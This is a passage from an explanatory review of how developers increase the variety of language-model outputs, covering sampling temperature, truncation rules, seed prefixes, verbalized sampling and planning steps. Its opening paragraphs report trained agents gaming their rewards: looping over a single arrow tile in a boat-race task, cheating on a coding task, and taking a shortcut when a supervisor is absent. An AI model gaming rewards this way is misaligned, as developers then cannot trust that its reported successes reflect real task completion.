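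Their boat race puzzle fits the explanation less well. The agent is meant to complete laps of a track but is rewarded for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Trained models stepped back and forth over a single arrow, which earned them an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove proper laps without any training on the puzzle. It earned a hidden reward of 48 but an observed reward of only 24, so the trained models would have had almost no incentive to switch to laps even if they had discovered them. Instructions helped more in this case. A related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, raised its hidden reward from −9 to 22 when the researchers told it to complete laps.

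After training, random sampling can also reduce how often a model cheats. In *Countdown-Code*, the larger model cheated in 96.3% of attempts when it always picked its most likely token, and still cheated in 85.0% at a temperature of 1. The smaller model's rate barely changed. A lower cheating rate does not necessarily mean that the model solved more problems honestly.

Exploration can permanently steer an agent away from a loophole only if the intended solution earns more under the reward as written. This is true on the island, where reaching the goal earns far more reward than drowning. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns more, so even an agent that had explored every route would still take it. The developer has to change the reward to prevent this.

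## Random sampling and noisy inputs after training

After training, a developer can vary a model's output by changing how a program samples text from it. The usual control is the temperature, which the developer can set for each request without extra computation. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely at every step, and the model's vocabulary contains many of them.

Suppose that at some point, ten sensible tokens share 99.9% of the probability, while 100,000 nonsensical ones share the remaining 0.1%. At a temperature of 1.2, the chance of drawing a nonsensical token is 1.4%. At 1.5 it is 18%, and at 2 it is 76%. Each nonsensical token is still far less likely than any sensible one, but there are ten thousand times as many of them.

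### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Many programs therefore discard unlikely tokens before drawing, then rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. There are three common rules:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's probability.

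Suppose a model faces two situations, each with five candidate tokens. In the first, it is confident and assigns them probabilities of 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. In the second, several tokens are reasonable, and the probabilities are 0.28, 0.24, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.12.

| Rule | Tokens kept, confident case | Tokens kept, open case |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k with k = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Top-p with p = 0.85 | 1 | 4 |
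| Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 | 1 | 5 |

Top-k keeps the same number of tokens no matter how confident the model is. Here it keeps two poor tokens in the confident case and discards two good ones in the open case.

Top-p may offer little protection if the program applies a high temperature first. In the example with 100,000 nonsensical tokens, the sensible ones hold only 24% of the probability at a temperature of 2, so a top-p of 0.9 lets in about 87,000 nonsensical tokens. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 would still exclude all 100,000, because each is about 3,000 times less likely than a sensible token.

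### Why noise at every token is blunt

The same temperature normally applies to every token, whether the token determines the plot of a story, the ending of a verb or the year of a battle. Suppose the only right token has a probability of 99.9% and 39 wrong ones share the rest equally. A temperature of 1.8 raises the chance of picking a wrong token from 0.1% to 10%, and a top-k of 40 removes none of the wrong ones.

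Meanwhile, the ideas may hardly vary. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gacha Decoding* that different sequences of tokens can express the same idea.

Khalid, Shapsough and Zualkernan (2026), in *Noise Steering for Controlled Text Generation*, ran into this problem with very short stories for Arabic reading tests, which need many different plots in language that young children can read. Raising the temperature to get new plots also brought in harder words. At a temperature of 1, the models ALLaM and Fanar wrote at a third-grade level. At 1.8, with a top-k of 40 or a top-p of 0.9, both wrote at a fifth- or sixth-grade level. An AI judge's quality scores fell from 7.2 out of 10 to about 5 for ALLaM, and from 8.0 to about 4 for Fanar.

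### Matching the amount of variety

A model's training text is one standard for how varied its output should be. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) took short openings from the text used to train OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and compared the real continuations with the model's.

Their measure is a version of the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different items a collection contains. For n texts, a program builds a table K of similarities, from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones, and calculates

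Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of K/n. A collection of n identical texts scores 1, and n unrelated texts score n. Two texts with a similarity of 0.5 score 1.75. Wu and Farnia's version also removes the variety that comes from the openings themselves.

With 20,000 openings, the real continuations scored 339. The model scored 297 at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off, 287 with a top-p of 0.9, and 219 when it always picked the most probable token. In that last case, the United Kingdom and the United States made up 40% of the country names the researchers counted, compared with 13% in the training text. A larger OLMo model with 7 billion parameters still scored 12% below its training text at a temperature of 1.

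Wu and Farnia then raised OLMo-1B's temperature until its output was about as varied as the training text, at about 1.9. The output's precision, the share that falls within the range of real continuations, was still lower, at 0.93 compared with 1.00 for the training text. The output was also less predictable to a separate language model, scoring 4.94 on average compared with 4.68 for the training text.

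The precision of 0.93 is for the study's standard continuations, which are only two tokens long. If every pair of tokens had a 7% chance of leaving the range of real text, a 100-token passage would stay within it about 3% of the time.

Wu and Farnia instead generate ten continuations for each opening and give more weight to the underused ones. When they asked for a vibrant city in North America, this lowered Vancouver's share from 19.8% to 13.7% and raised Miami's from 1.8% to 4.6%. Precision was 0.98, but the reweighted text was too predictable. Its average surprise was 3.71, compared with 4.68 for the training text. Wu and Farnia count this as an improvement, although the high-temperature output was closer to 4.68. In a separate test, reweighting increased OLMo's variety score by only about 3%.

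### Annealing tokens or whole texts

Changing probabilities with a temperature is also known as annealing. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms. Local annealing, the usual method, raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales at every step. Global annealing does the same to the probability of a whole text y:

p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(y′)^(1/T)

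where the sum runs over all possible texts y′.

The two can differ greatly. Suppose a model starts a sentence with "The" 60% of the time and can then finish it in ten equally likely ways. The other 40% of the time, it starts with "A", which has only one possible ending. Each sentence with "The" then has a probability of 6%, and the sentence with "A" has a probability of 40%. The table shows how often the sentence starts with "The".

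| Temperature | Local annealing | Global annealing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 18% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 55% | 79% |

At a low temperature, global annealing favours the most probable complete sentence, which starts with "A", while local annealing favours "The" because it is the more likely first word. At a high temperature, global annealing shifts towards "The", which begins more of the possible sentences, while local annealing moves the first word closer to an even split.

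According to the paper, global annealing tends to keep text more coherent, but exact sampling is impractical because it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible texts. The paper approximates it by drawing a pool of candidates with local annealing and giving each a weight of p(y)^(1/T)/q(y), where q(y) is the probability that the sampler would produce that candidate. In the example, if the pool is drawn at temperature 1 and the target temperature is 2, each sentence starting with "The" gets 2.6 times the weight of the sentence starting with "A".

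Even exact global annealing would draw each text independently, so two draws could still contain the same idea. The paper's method instead chooses a whole set of answers from the pool at once. The probability of a set depends on the quality of each answer and on the determinant that Chen and colleagues used as a training reward, so the program never chooses a set with two identical answers. The paper proves that the error relative to the ideal distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/N for a pool of N candidates. On school mathematics problems, the method made the answers more varied, but pass@k stayed within 0.01 of its previous level, so the model didn't solve noticeably more problems.

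### Seed-conditioning

A developer can also leave the output probabilities alone and put the randomness into the input. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, do this with seed-conditioning:

1. The developer attaches a random, meaningless prefix, such as ten capital letters, to each training example.
2. The model learns to write each example after its prefix.
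3. At test time, the developer gives the model new random prefixes.
4. The model can then use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The prefix is the only source of randomness, so the same prefix should always give the same answer.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested this on artificial tasks, where a program can check every output. Their creativity score is

(number of different outputs that are coherent and not in the training data) / (total number of outputs)

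A model therefore gets no credit for nonsense, for copying its training data or for repeating itself.

One of the tasks, sibling discovery, uses 5 "parents" with 500 "children" each. The model is trained only on triples that name two children and then their parent, never on the full list of families. If the training data contains "e, d, Y" and "g, f, Y", then e and g are both children of Y, and "e, g, Y" is a correct new triple. The triple "e, d, X" is incoherent because e and d belong to Y. In the paper's worked example, three of eight outputs are incoherent, two are copies of training examples and one repeats another output. Only the other two count, so the score is 2/8, or 0.25.

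There are about 1.25 million possible triples, and the larger model in the study trained on 50,000, so at least 96% were not in its training data. The easiest way to make a triple is to choose the parent first and then two of its children, but the parent comes last in the text. Nagarajan and colleagues compare this to wordplay such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", where the writer needs the punchline before starting the question.

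They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and an 86-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on this and three similar tasks. Seed-conditioning produced Gemma's highest scores. Without a random prefix, Gemma scored almost zero even with temperature sampling. Its outputs were often coherent, but it had collapsed to producing very few original ones. This makes the comparison less impressive, since almost any source of variety would have beaten that baseline.

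GPT-2 gives a better comparison because temperature sampling worked on it to some extent. With random prefixes, GPT-2 scored well even under greedy decoding, and it scored higher than without them at any given temperature. Longer prefixes also helped. On sibling discovery, the gain came from more varied outputs, and the model copied its training data about as often with prefixes as without them. The paper's best-known gain, nearly fivefold, came from a separate method, training models to predict several tokens at once.

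Nagarajan and colleagues don't know why random prefixes work at all, since nothing connects a prefix to the example that follows it. They offer three possible reasons why prefixes can beat temperature:

- GPT-2 used a top-k of 50, which limited temperature sampling to 50 tokens at each step. A different prefix can bring a different 50 tokens within reach. This may explain the gain on sibling discovery and on one other task, but the remaining two tasks have fewer than 50 tokens in total, and Gemma did not use top-k.
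- With a prefix, the model may need to work out only one idea. Without it, the model has to calculate next-token probabilities that cover every possible idea at once.
- The prefix may help the model coordinate several random choices before it starts writing.

They describe the last two as speculative. The method requires special training, whereas anyone can change the temperature. The evidence for the method comes from small models on toy tasks, and it did not help a diffusion model, which fills in the tokens of a text over many passes instead of writing from left to right.

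### Random text in an ordinary prompt

It would be more convenient to put random text into the prompt of a model that has had no special training. One random token can be enough to vary the output when the model has no task. *Moir* (2026) reports that when OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, a chat model, generated text without a prompt, it began with the marker that opens an assistant's turn in over 52% of cases. When one random token came first, no opening token appeared in more than 0.66% of cases.

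Random text has less effect when the prompt contains a real request. In *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, Agrawal and Goyal (2026) made each of 100 requests, such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors", 100 times, with and without an unrelated random word in front. The table shows the median number of different items among the 1,000 that each model listed per request.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With a random word |
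|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 4B | 18 | 35 |
| Mistral Large | 21 | 26 |
| Nova Pro | 31 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 18 |

The gains are statistically reliable, but most are small, as Agrawal and Goyal acknowledge. Even Gemma, the smallest model and the one that improved most, named only 35 different items in 1,000 attempts. Adding as many as ten random words worked no better than adding one.

Another method is to tell the model to use the random text. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), the model first writes its own random string and then derives its answer from it. Geng and colleagues tested a version in which a program supplies the string, using newer models and real open-ended requests. When measuring variety, they counted only answers whose quality was above 95% of the average quality from ordinary sampling.

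On open-ended chat with Claude Opus 4.8, 256 answers based on random strings covered about as many different ideas as 7 answers from Geng and colleagues' method, in which a program chooses at random from options that the model lists. When each prompt instead told the model to answer as a randomly chosen persona, 256 answers matched about 23 from that method. When the prompts asked for lists of different answers, 256 answers matched about 55. A likely explanation for the gap between personas and strings is that a persona gives the model something to write about, which a string of letters doesn't do unless the model has learned to use it.

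These tests do not show how well seed-conditioning would work on real tasks, because none of the models had trained with random prefixes. The closest evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who used seed numbers in mathematics training but removed them afterwards.

A meaningful change to the input can also increase variety without any randomness. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) had models reason in one of 14 non-English languages and then answer in English. Over 15 attempts at each question, Qwen3-8B gave an average of about 4.3 different answers when reasoning in English and 5.4 when reasoning in another language. Quality fell slightly, from 96.8 to 95.8 out of 100. Mixing languages across the 15 attempts increased variety further.

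### Noise inside the network

Khalid and colleagues also tried adding noise inside the model. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. While the model wrote a story, they added random numbers to this list after selected layers. The noise was 17.5% as large as the typical values in each model's residual stream. It faded to zero as the story went on, so it mostly affected the opening, where the model introduces the characters and setting.

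They generated 50 stories per model with each method. The table compares results at a temperature of 1 with and without noise in the residual stream. It also shows how many stories were too repetitive or incoherent to use at a temperature of 1.8 without noise.

| Model | Vendi score, without → with noise | Quality out of 10, without → with noise | Unusable at temperature 1.8, top-k / top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
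| ALLaM | 7.14 → 8.42 | 7.23 → little change | 0% / 4% |
| AceGPT | 9.95 → 10.23 | 5.78 → 5.11 | 84% / 80% |
| Fanar | 8.47 → 8.61 | 7.97 → 8.33 | 2% / 0% |
| Jais | 4.71 → 7.09 | 8.08 → 6.97 | 0% / 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 10.45 → 11.64 | 4.64 → 3.67 | 50% / 66% |

All 250 stories written with residual-stream noise were usable. The reading level stayed the same for every model except Phi-4-mini, the only one not built mainly for Arabic. This supports the idea that noise inside the network can change a story without making its vocabulary harder.

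The method is not clearly better than raising the temperature in every case, though. The gain in variety was small for AceGPT and Fanar, and quality fell for three of the five models. For Jais, a temperature of 1.8 with top-k gave a Vendi score of 6.37 and a quality of 8.18, which many developers would prefer. Khalid and colleagues also tested only one high temperature, so a lower one might have avoided most of the unusable stories.

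The damage from noise depends heavily on where it enters the model. Adding noise to the numbers that represent each new token, before the first layer, made every Phi-4-mini story unusable. Noise in the attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, ruined 28% of ALLaM's stories and 34% of Fanar's. Adding more of this noise where attention was concentrated on a few tokens, and less elsewhere, reduced those figures to 0% and 2%. These methods all require access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give.

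### Long searches for ideas

Someone looking for a research topic or a business idea may want to see hundreds of possibilities, but many methods start repeating themselves long before that. Luo, King and colleagues, in *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, propose a method for such searches called recoding-decoding:

1. A program picks one of 2,000 common nouns at random and puts a phrase such as "Related to FOOD" before the request.
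2. It starts the next sentence of the answer with the first three letters of a random common word.
3. The model completes the sentence at its usual settings. The program repeats this with new letters until the answer is long enough.
4. A second pass corrects the grammar.

If the request is for a world history topic, "FOOD" and the letters "Pas" might lead to pasta and the Silk Road, while "SKY" and "Tib" might lead to Tibetan sky burials. The randomness affects the subject of each sentence, and the model writes the rest normally. This avoids many of the grammar and spelling errors that a high temperature causes.

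In 1,000 trials, the researchers asked GPT-5.1 for five interesting battlefields in world history. Ordinary sampling produced only 19 different battlefields, all in Europe and America, while recoding-decoding produced 1,307 around the world. The relevance score fell slightly, from 1.00 to 0.98. If that score is the share of relevant entries, about 100 of the 5,000 entries were irrelevant, and some may be among the 1,307. The final pass doesn't check facts, because the researchers found that fact-checking could push the answers back towards conventional ones. A user would therefore need to check that an unfamiliar battle took place.

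The advantage also held on other subjects. In 1,000 runs on each of 50 brainstorming topics, recoding-decoding found nearly all the groups of ideas that ordinary sampling found, while ordinary sampling found only 30–40% of those from recoding-decoding. After 1,000 runs, recoding-decoding was still producing new ideas at a nearly constant rate on some topics, such as advertising campaigns, but it had slowed down on topics with fewer possible answers, such as fashion accessories. For book topics on 18th-century history, it also beat sampling at a temperature of 1.6 with the same kind of grammar correction.

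On 100 open-ended prompts, the researchers checked how often five answers to the same prompt were all different. All five differed for 95% of prompts with recoding-decoding, 15% with ordinary sampling and 82% when people answered.

Random nouns seem to help much more here than random words did in Agrawal and Goyal's test. One likely reason is that the phrase "Related to" is an instruction to use the noun, though the two studies also used different models and tasks. The three-letter beginnings influence the output more directly, because the model has to continue from them.

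The grammar pass doubles the number of tokens. The method also works best with an interface that lets the model continue a given text, which many providers no longer offer, though a chat prompt can imitate it fairly well. A more basic limitation is that Luo and colleagues measured the relevance and variety of the ideas but left users to judge their quality, so the results do not show that a person who sees 1,307 battlefields chooses a better subject than one who sees 19.

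## Sampling from a list of explicit alternatives

A developer can ask a model to write out several different answers and have a program pick one at random. The earlier answers are in the model's context, so it can avoid repeating them, and the method works even when the model is nearly certain about each token. Putting random text in the prompt helps little when a model strongly favours one answer, because most random strings still produce that answer.

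### Why one typical answer wins

Training a language model to predict a huge body of text produces a base model that gives fairly varied answers. Developers then usually train it to produce answers like those that raters preferred when comparing pairs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this second step removes variety because raters favour familiar text. They call this tendency typicality bias and link it to older findings in psychology, including that people come to like things they have seen often.

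They write the reward that raters give to an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

where r_true is how good the answer really is, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives it, and α is the weight that raters put on typicality. Preference training then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's answers. It measures how far the policy has moved from the base model, and β scales the penalty for moving.

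At the best policy, r − β log(π/π_ref) has the same value for every answer. Otherwise, shifting a little probability from an answer with a low value to one with a high value would raise the total. Solving for π gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Putting in the raters' reward turns the typicality term into an extra power of π_ref:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

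If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them. Training then raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, which is the same as sampling whole answers at a temperature below 1. The more typical answers are therefore favored among equally good ones, and open-ended requests, such as for a joke or a story, have many equally good answers.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α using HelpSteer, a public set of rated answers. In 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, the more typical answer tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another.

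With α = 0.57 and, for example, β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. An answer that the base model gives twice as often as an equally good one then becomes about 100 times (2^6.7) as likely.

This overstates the measured effect, because the estimates of α use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 20 tokens each, the measured weight would change the base model's odds from 2-to-1 to only about 2.4-to-1. But the probabilities of whole answers often differ by much more than 2-to-1. Raters favoured the more typical answer by odds of 1.42 to 1 when the difference in typicality was one standard deviation. That is a reward difference of 0.35, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the base model's odds in favour of the more typical answer by about 33.

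The more typical of two equally correct answers may also be clearer, in which case part of α reflects a real difference in quality. Zhang and colleagues found a similar tendency in four more sets of preferences, where the preferred answer was the more typical one 54–62% of the time. They could not match those pairs for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the sets.

### Other causes of sameness

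Typicality bias can't be the whole explanation, because much of the variety disappears before preference training begins. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from successive versions of Tulu-3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Variety fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and then to 10.8% after preference training. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for more than two thirds of the loss.

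Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same order of events with a different test. They asked models to make random choices with stated probabilities and measured the error in the results on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. For the open model OLMo-2, the error was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The error also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in a Mistral model whose developers describe its training as supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

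More training doesn't have this effect by itself. Qwen2.5-7B had an error of 0.20, and a version trained on trillions more tokens, without instructions, had an error of 0.17. The version trained to follow instructions had an error of 0.54.

The example answers used in fine-tuning seem to strongly affect how varied a model's answers are. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that models that fit those examples more closely give less varied answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the make-up of the examples determines when variety falls and how sharply, and recommends that developers who want variety collect examples from several different models. It also notes that some loss of variety is worthwhile, since summaries lost the most variety of meaning but improved a lot in quality. Fine-tuned models don't always lack variety.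 *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are more varied than the text they are supposed to match.

### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling is a prompt that Zhang and colleagues designed to restore the lost variety without retraining the model. A developer asks the model to sample, for example, five responses from the full range of possible responses and to state a probability for each. To get more unusual answers, the developer can ask for responses with probabilities below 0.10. A program can then use all five or draw one, either with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities.

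Zhang and colleagues explain the method by comparing the most typical replies to three kinds of prompt. The most typical reply to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is the most typical coffee joke. The most typical reply to a request for five jokes is a typical list, whose items have to differ. If the request also asks for probabilities, the most typical reply is a list with weights, which could match how often the base model would give each joke. Their proof that such a match is possible assumes that the model states accurate probabilities.

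Their test on US states suggests that it sometimes does. They counted how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web text and compared the counts with the probabilities that models stated. The KL divergence between the two was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet. It was 0.44 for a list that names each state once, which gives every state the same weight.

In creative writing, verbalized sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer at a time. When asked five times for a joke about cars, one model repeated the same joke about a flat tyre, but with verbalized sampling it told five different jokes. The table compares the two methods with a plain list. The first three rows show people's ratings of how different two outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The other rows show averages over several models.

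| Measure | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Difference between stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Difference between jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Valid answers found in 100 attempts | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| Factual questions, top answer correct | 31.0% | 31.3% | 32.9% |
| Harmful requests refused | 98.2% | 97.2% | 97.5% |

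A plain list produced 93% of the gain for jokes but hardly any for stories. The human ratings cover only 30 pairs of outputs per method for each kind of writing, and the outputs for each kind came from a single model, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Accuracy did not fall on 300 factual questions. On 353 harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by 0.8 percentage points, or about three requests. This drop is smaller than the variation between models, and the plain list did slightly worse.

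The effect on quality varied by model. An AI judge's score for poems fell from 68.6 to 63.7 for GPT-4.1 but rose from 60.6 to 69.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones from the same companies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle to write several answers and estimate their probabilities at the same time. The method also takes more computation if the user needs only one answer, because the model still writes the others.

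### Whether the probabilities matter

Later work supports asking for several answers at once, but casts doubt on the need for probabilities. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It chose A in all 200 calls, although it described the distribution correctly when asked. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls.

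A higher temperature could not have fixed this. On some of these tasks, the top option's score was more than 14 points above the next one's. The temperature formula gives about 17 as the temperature needed for a 70–30 split, but the model's interface allows at most 2. Eight prompts that asked for one choice per call, including one with step-by-step instructions for sampling, all had average errors of at least 0.43. Asking the model either to state probabilities or to list example draws reduced the error to 0.03.

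Other comparisons also favour the plain list or show little difference. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested both methods on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid answers when the prompt simply asked for all of them and 87.2% when it also asked for probabilities. With the request in the system prompt, where Zhang and colleagues put theirs, the figures were 76.3% and 77.6%. Asking for probabilities raised a small Llama model's coverage by 1.4 points with the request in one position and by 6.3 in the other. The position of the request therefore often mattered more than whether it mentioned probabilities.

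Geng and colleagues found that plain lists often beat every earlier method they tried, including verbalized sampling. They suspect their result differs from Zhang and colleagues' because they tuned the length of the lists and generated up to 512 answers per prompt, whereas earlier work used about 8 to 32.

Stated probabilities are more clearly useful when the aim is to predict how often people would give each answer. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 opinion-poll questions as 100 different people and combined the answers, the error was 0.46. Asking once for the distribution of answers reduced it to 0.22. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people in psychology experiments, reports the same pattern for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. On experiments presented as text, the median divergence from people's answers was 0.29 for ten repeated draws and 0.11 for a stated distribution.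 A developer who only wants a wide range of ideas can probably leave the probabilities out.

### Choosing one decision at a time

A single list has a limited length. If a model lists too many options, the later ones become repetitive or poor, and a second list from the same prompt tends to resemble the first. Geng and colleagues' method, Gacha Decoding, avoids this by drawing each part of an answer separately:

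1. The model names the decisions that will shape the answer, such as a story's setting, main character and narrator, without making them.
2. For the first decision, it lists distinct options, and a random number generator picks one with equal chances.
3. For each later decision, it lists options that fit the choices already made, and the generator picks again.
4. The model proposes several complete plans that combine the choices, the generator picks one, and the model writes the answer.

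Six decisions with five options each give 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations, though the model never lists more than five options at a time. Earlier choices also lead to options that would not appear in a general list. For example, once the generator has picked ancient Rome as the setting, the model may list a gladiator or a conspiracy in the senate.

In the open-ended chat test with Claude Opus 4.8, 256 answers from Gacha Decoding were 7.1 times as varied as 256 from ordinary sampling. Gacha Decoding needed about 12 answers to cover as many different ideas as 256 from verbalized sampling. It also produced kinds of answers that no other method did. For example, when asked for a horror story set in a Singapore apartment, Claude wrote several in the second person with Gacha Decoding, but only third-person stories with the other methods.

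Variety increased with the model's ability under Gacha Decoding, but stagnated or fell under ordinary sampling. A stronger model is better at following an instruction to list distinct options, even if its own choice among them has become more predictable. The gain persisted when the model always picked its most likely token, so the random number generator was enough to supply the variety. The figures compare methods by number of answers, but Gacha Decoding requires the model to write several lists and plans for each answer. Its advantage over plain lists must therefore be smaller when the methods are compared by the computation they use.

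### A design agent that chooses before it codes

Choosing an option at random before starting work is especially useful for agents that write code, because randomness in the code itself can break it. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (Zhang, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Google Labs that turns a written request into the screens of an app or website. Repeated runs of the same request tended to produce the same colours and fonts. For example, five runs for a meditation app all produced light sage-green screens with the same headline font.

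The researchers added a planning step in which the model proposes three options, labelled Safe, Premium and Experimental, and scores each by how conventional it is. An option can be a theme, which fixes the main colour, light or dark mode, two fonts and the roundness of corners, or a full description of a picture for an image generator. A program scales the scores to add up to 1, raises each to the power 1/τ, rescales them, and draws one option using the results as probabilities. The temperature τ affects only this draw, and the agent then writes the code with its usual, fixed settings. For example, if the scaled scores are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and τ = 2, the program takes their square roots (0.837, 0.447 and 0.316) and divides each by their total, 1.600, which gives probabilities of about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

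| Temperature τ | Safe | Premium | Experimental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The draw is between three complete designs, so a high temperature can't let in thousands of nonsensical options, as it can when a model picks tokens.

Zhang, Bui and colleagues tested themes and pictures separately on 168 requests. The next table covers 83 short, open-ended ones, each run five times on both mobile and desktop screens. Without the planning step, the agent used the same option in all five runs, and the similarity between screens was 0.677. An AI judge compared each screen made with the step to one made without it, and the last two columns give the wins for screens made with the step divided by their losses.

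| Temperature τ | Options used in five runs (themes) | Similarity of screens (themes) | Wins per loss (themes) | Wins per loss (pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.10 | 0.656 | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 2.59 | 0.609 | 0.93 | 1.32 |
| 1.5 | 2.84 | 0.584 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 2.87 | 0.544 | 1.10 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 2.94 | 0.544 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Sampling themes clearly made the screens more varied, mostly in colour and lettering and less in page structure, but it did not clearly make them better. The judge preferred the varied themes at only one of five temperatures, by about 322 wins to 293 losses, which could easily be chance. Sampling pictures hardly changed how similar whole screens were, but at τ = 1 it won about 355 comparisons and lost 268. On the 85 more detailed requests, the best temperature for pictures was 1.5, so the best setting may depend on the kind of request.

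The researchers then tested both draws together in a live product for 54 days. They assigned 10% of users to the planning step and 10% to a control group, and the two groups created 3.39 million tasks.

| Measure | Control | With planning step | Relative change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction rate | 37.91% | 38.05% | +0.4% (−2.0 to +2.7) |
| Thumbs-down ratings per 1,000 screens | 0.197 | 0.168 | −14.6% (−32.8 to +3.5) |
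| Tasks finished within 100 seconds | 71.71% | 70.80% | −1.3% (−2.2 to −0.3) |
| Server errors | 0.762% | 0.799% | +4.9% (+0.1 to +9.6) |
| Daily active users, added up over all days | 247,399 | 244,249 | −1.3% (−2.5 to −0.1) |

A language model judged 87,416 conversations to measure the correction rate, which is how often users asked the agent to fix or redo something. An interim look after nine days showed a rise in corrections, but the full test did not. The drop in thumbs-down ratings is based on 366 ratings in one group and 430 in the other, and its interval includes zero. Users also did not export more of the designs to code or design tools.

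The drawbacks are clearer. About 15,000 more tasks took longer than 100 seconds than expected from the control group's rate, and server errors rose. There were also slightly fewer active users, though the researchers can't tell whether people left because of the planning step or the groups differed from the start.

The temperature settings may partly explain the flat results. The live test used a temperature of 1.5 for themes and 2 for pictures, and each had done worse than the ordinary agent in the offline comparison. The offline tests never combined the two draws. Partway through the live test, the company also replaced the model that generates the screens but didn't adjust the temperatures. Another possible reason is that a user who makes a request once sees only one design, so they don't benefit from the variety between runs but may get the Experimental option when the Safe one would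 have been better.

None of the tests compared the method with a plain list, an equal-chance draw or a higher token temperature. The tests therefore show the effect of the whole planning step, but not whether the scores and the adjustable temperature contribute to it.

### Product ideas and variety from outside the model

Someone looking for a new product can discard every idea except the best, so a varied set is worth more than its average quality suggests. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared ideas from students and from GPT-4 for products aimed at college students and priced under $50. Potential customers rated how likely they were to buy each product. GPT-4's ideas scored higher on average and were seven times as likely to be in the top 10%. Better sales pitches did not explain the difference, since the students' ideas scored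 about the same after an AI model rewrote them in its own style.

But GPT-4's ideas resembled one another much more than the students' ideas did. Terwiesch and colleagues found the same lack of variety when they reanalysed data from three earlier studies of AI and creativity. Newer models gave more varied ideas, but still less varied than people's.

Several remedies brought the variety close to the human level. Combining ideas from different companies' models, telling the model to reason in steps, and giving it randomly assigned personas or design constraints all helped. In one of the most successful methods, people identified unmet needs and the model proposed solutions. An idea in this study is a match between a need and a solution, so a person who picks an unusual need has already moved the model away from its usual answers.

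Terwiesch and colleagues also asked the model for more ideas. As the number grew from 100 to 1,000, the ideas covered steadily more of the range of possible products, with no sign of levelling off, and came close to the coverage of human ideas. Even then, some areas that people had explored remained hard for the model to reach.

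## Keeping a varied population of solutions

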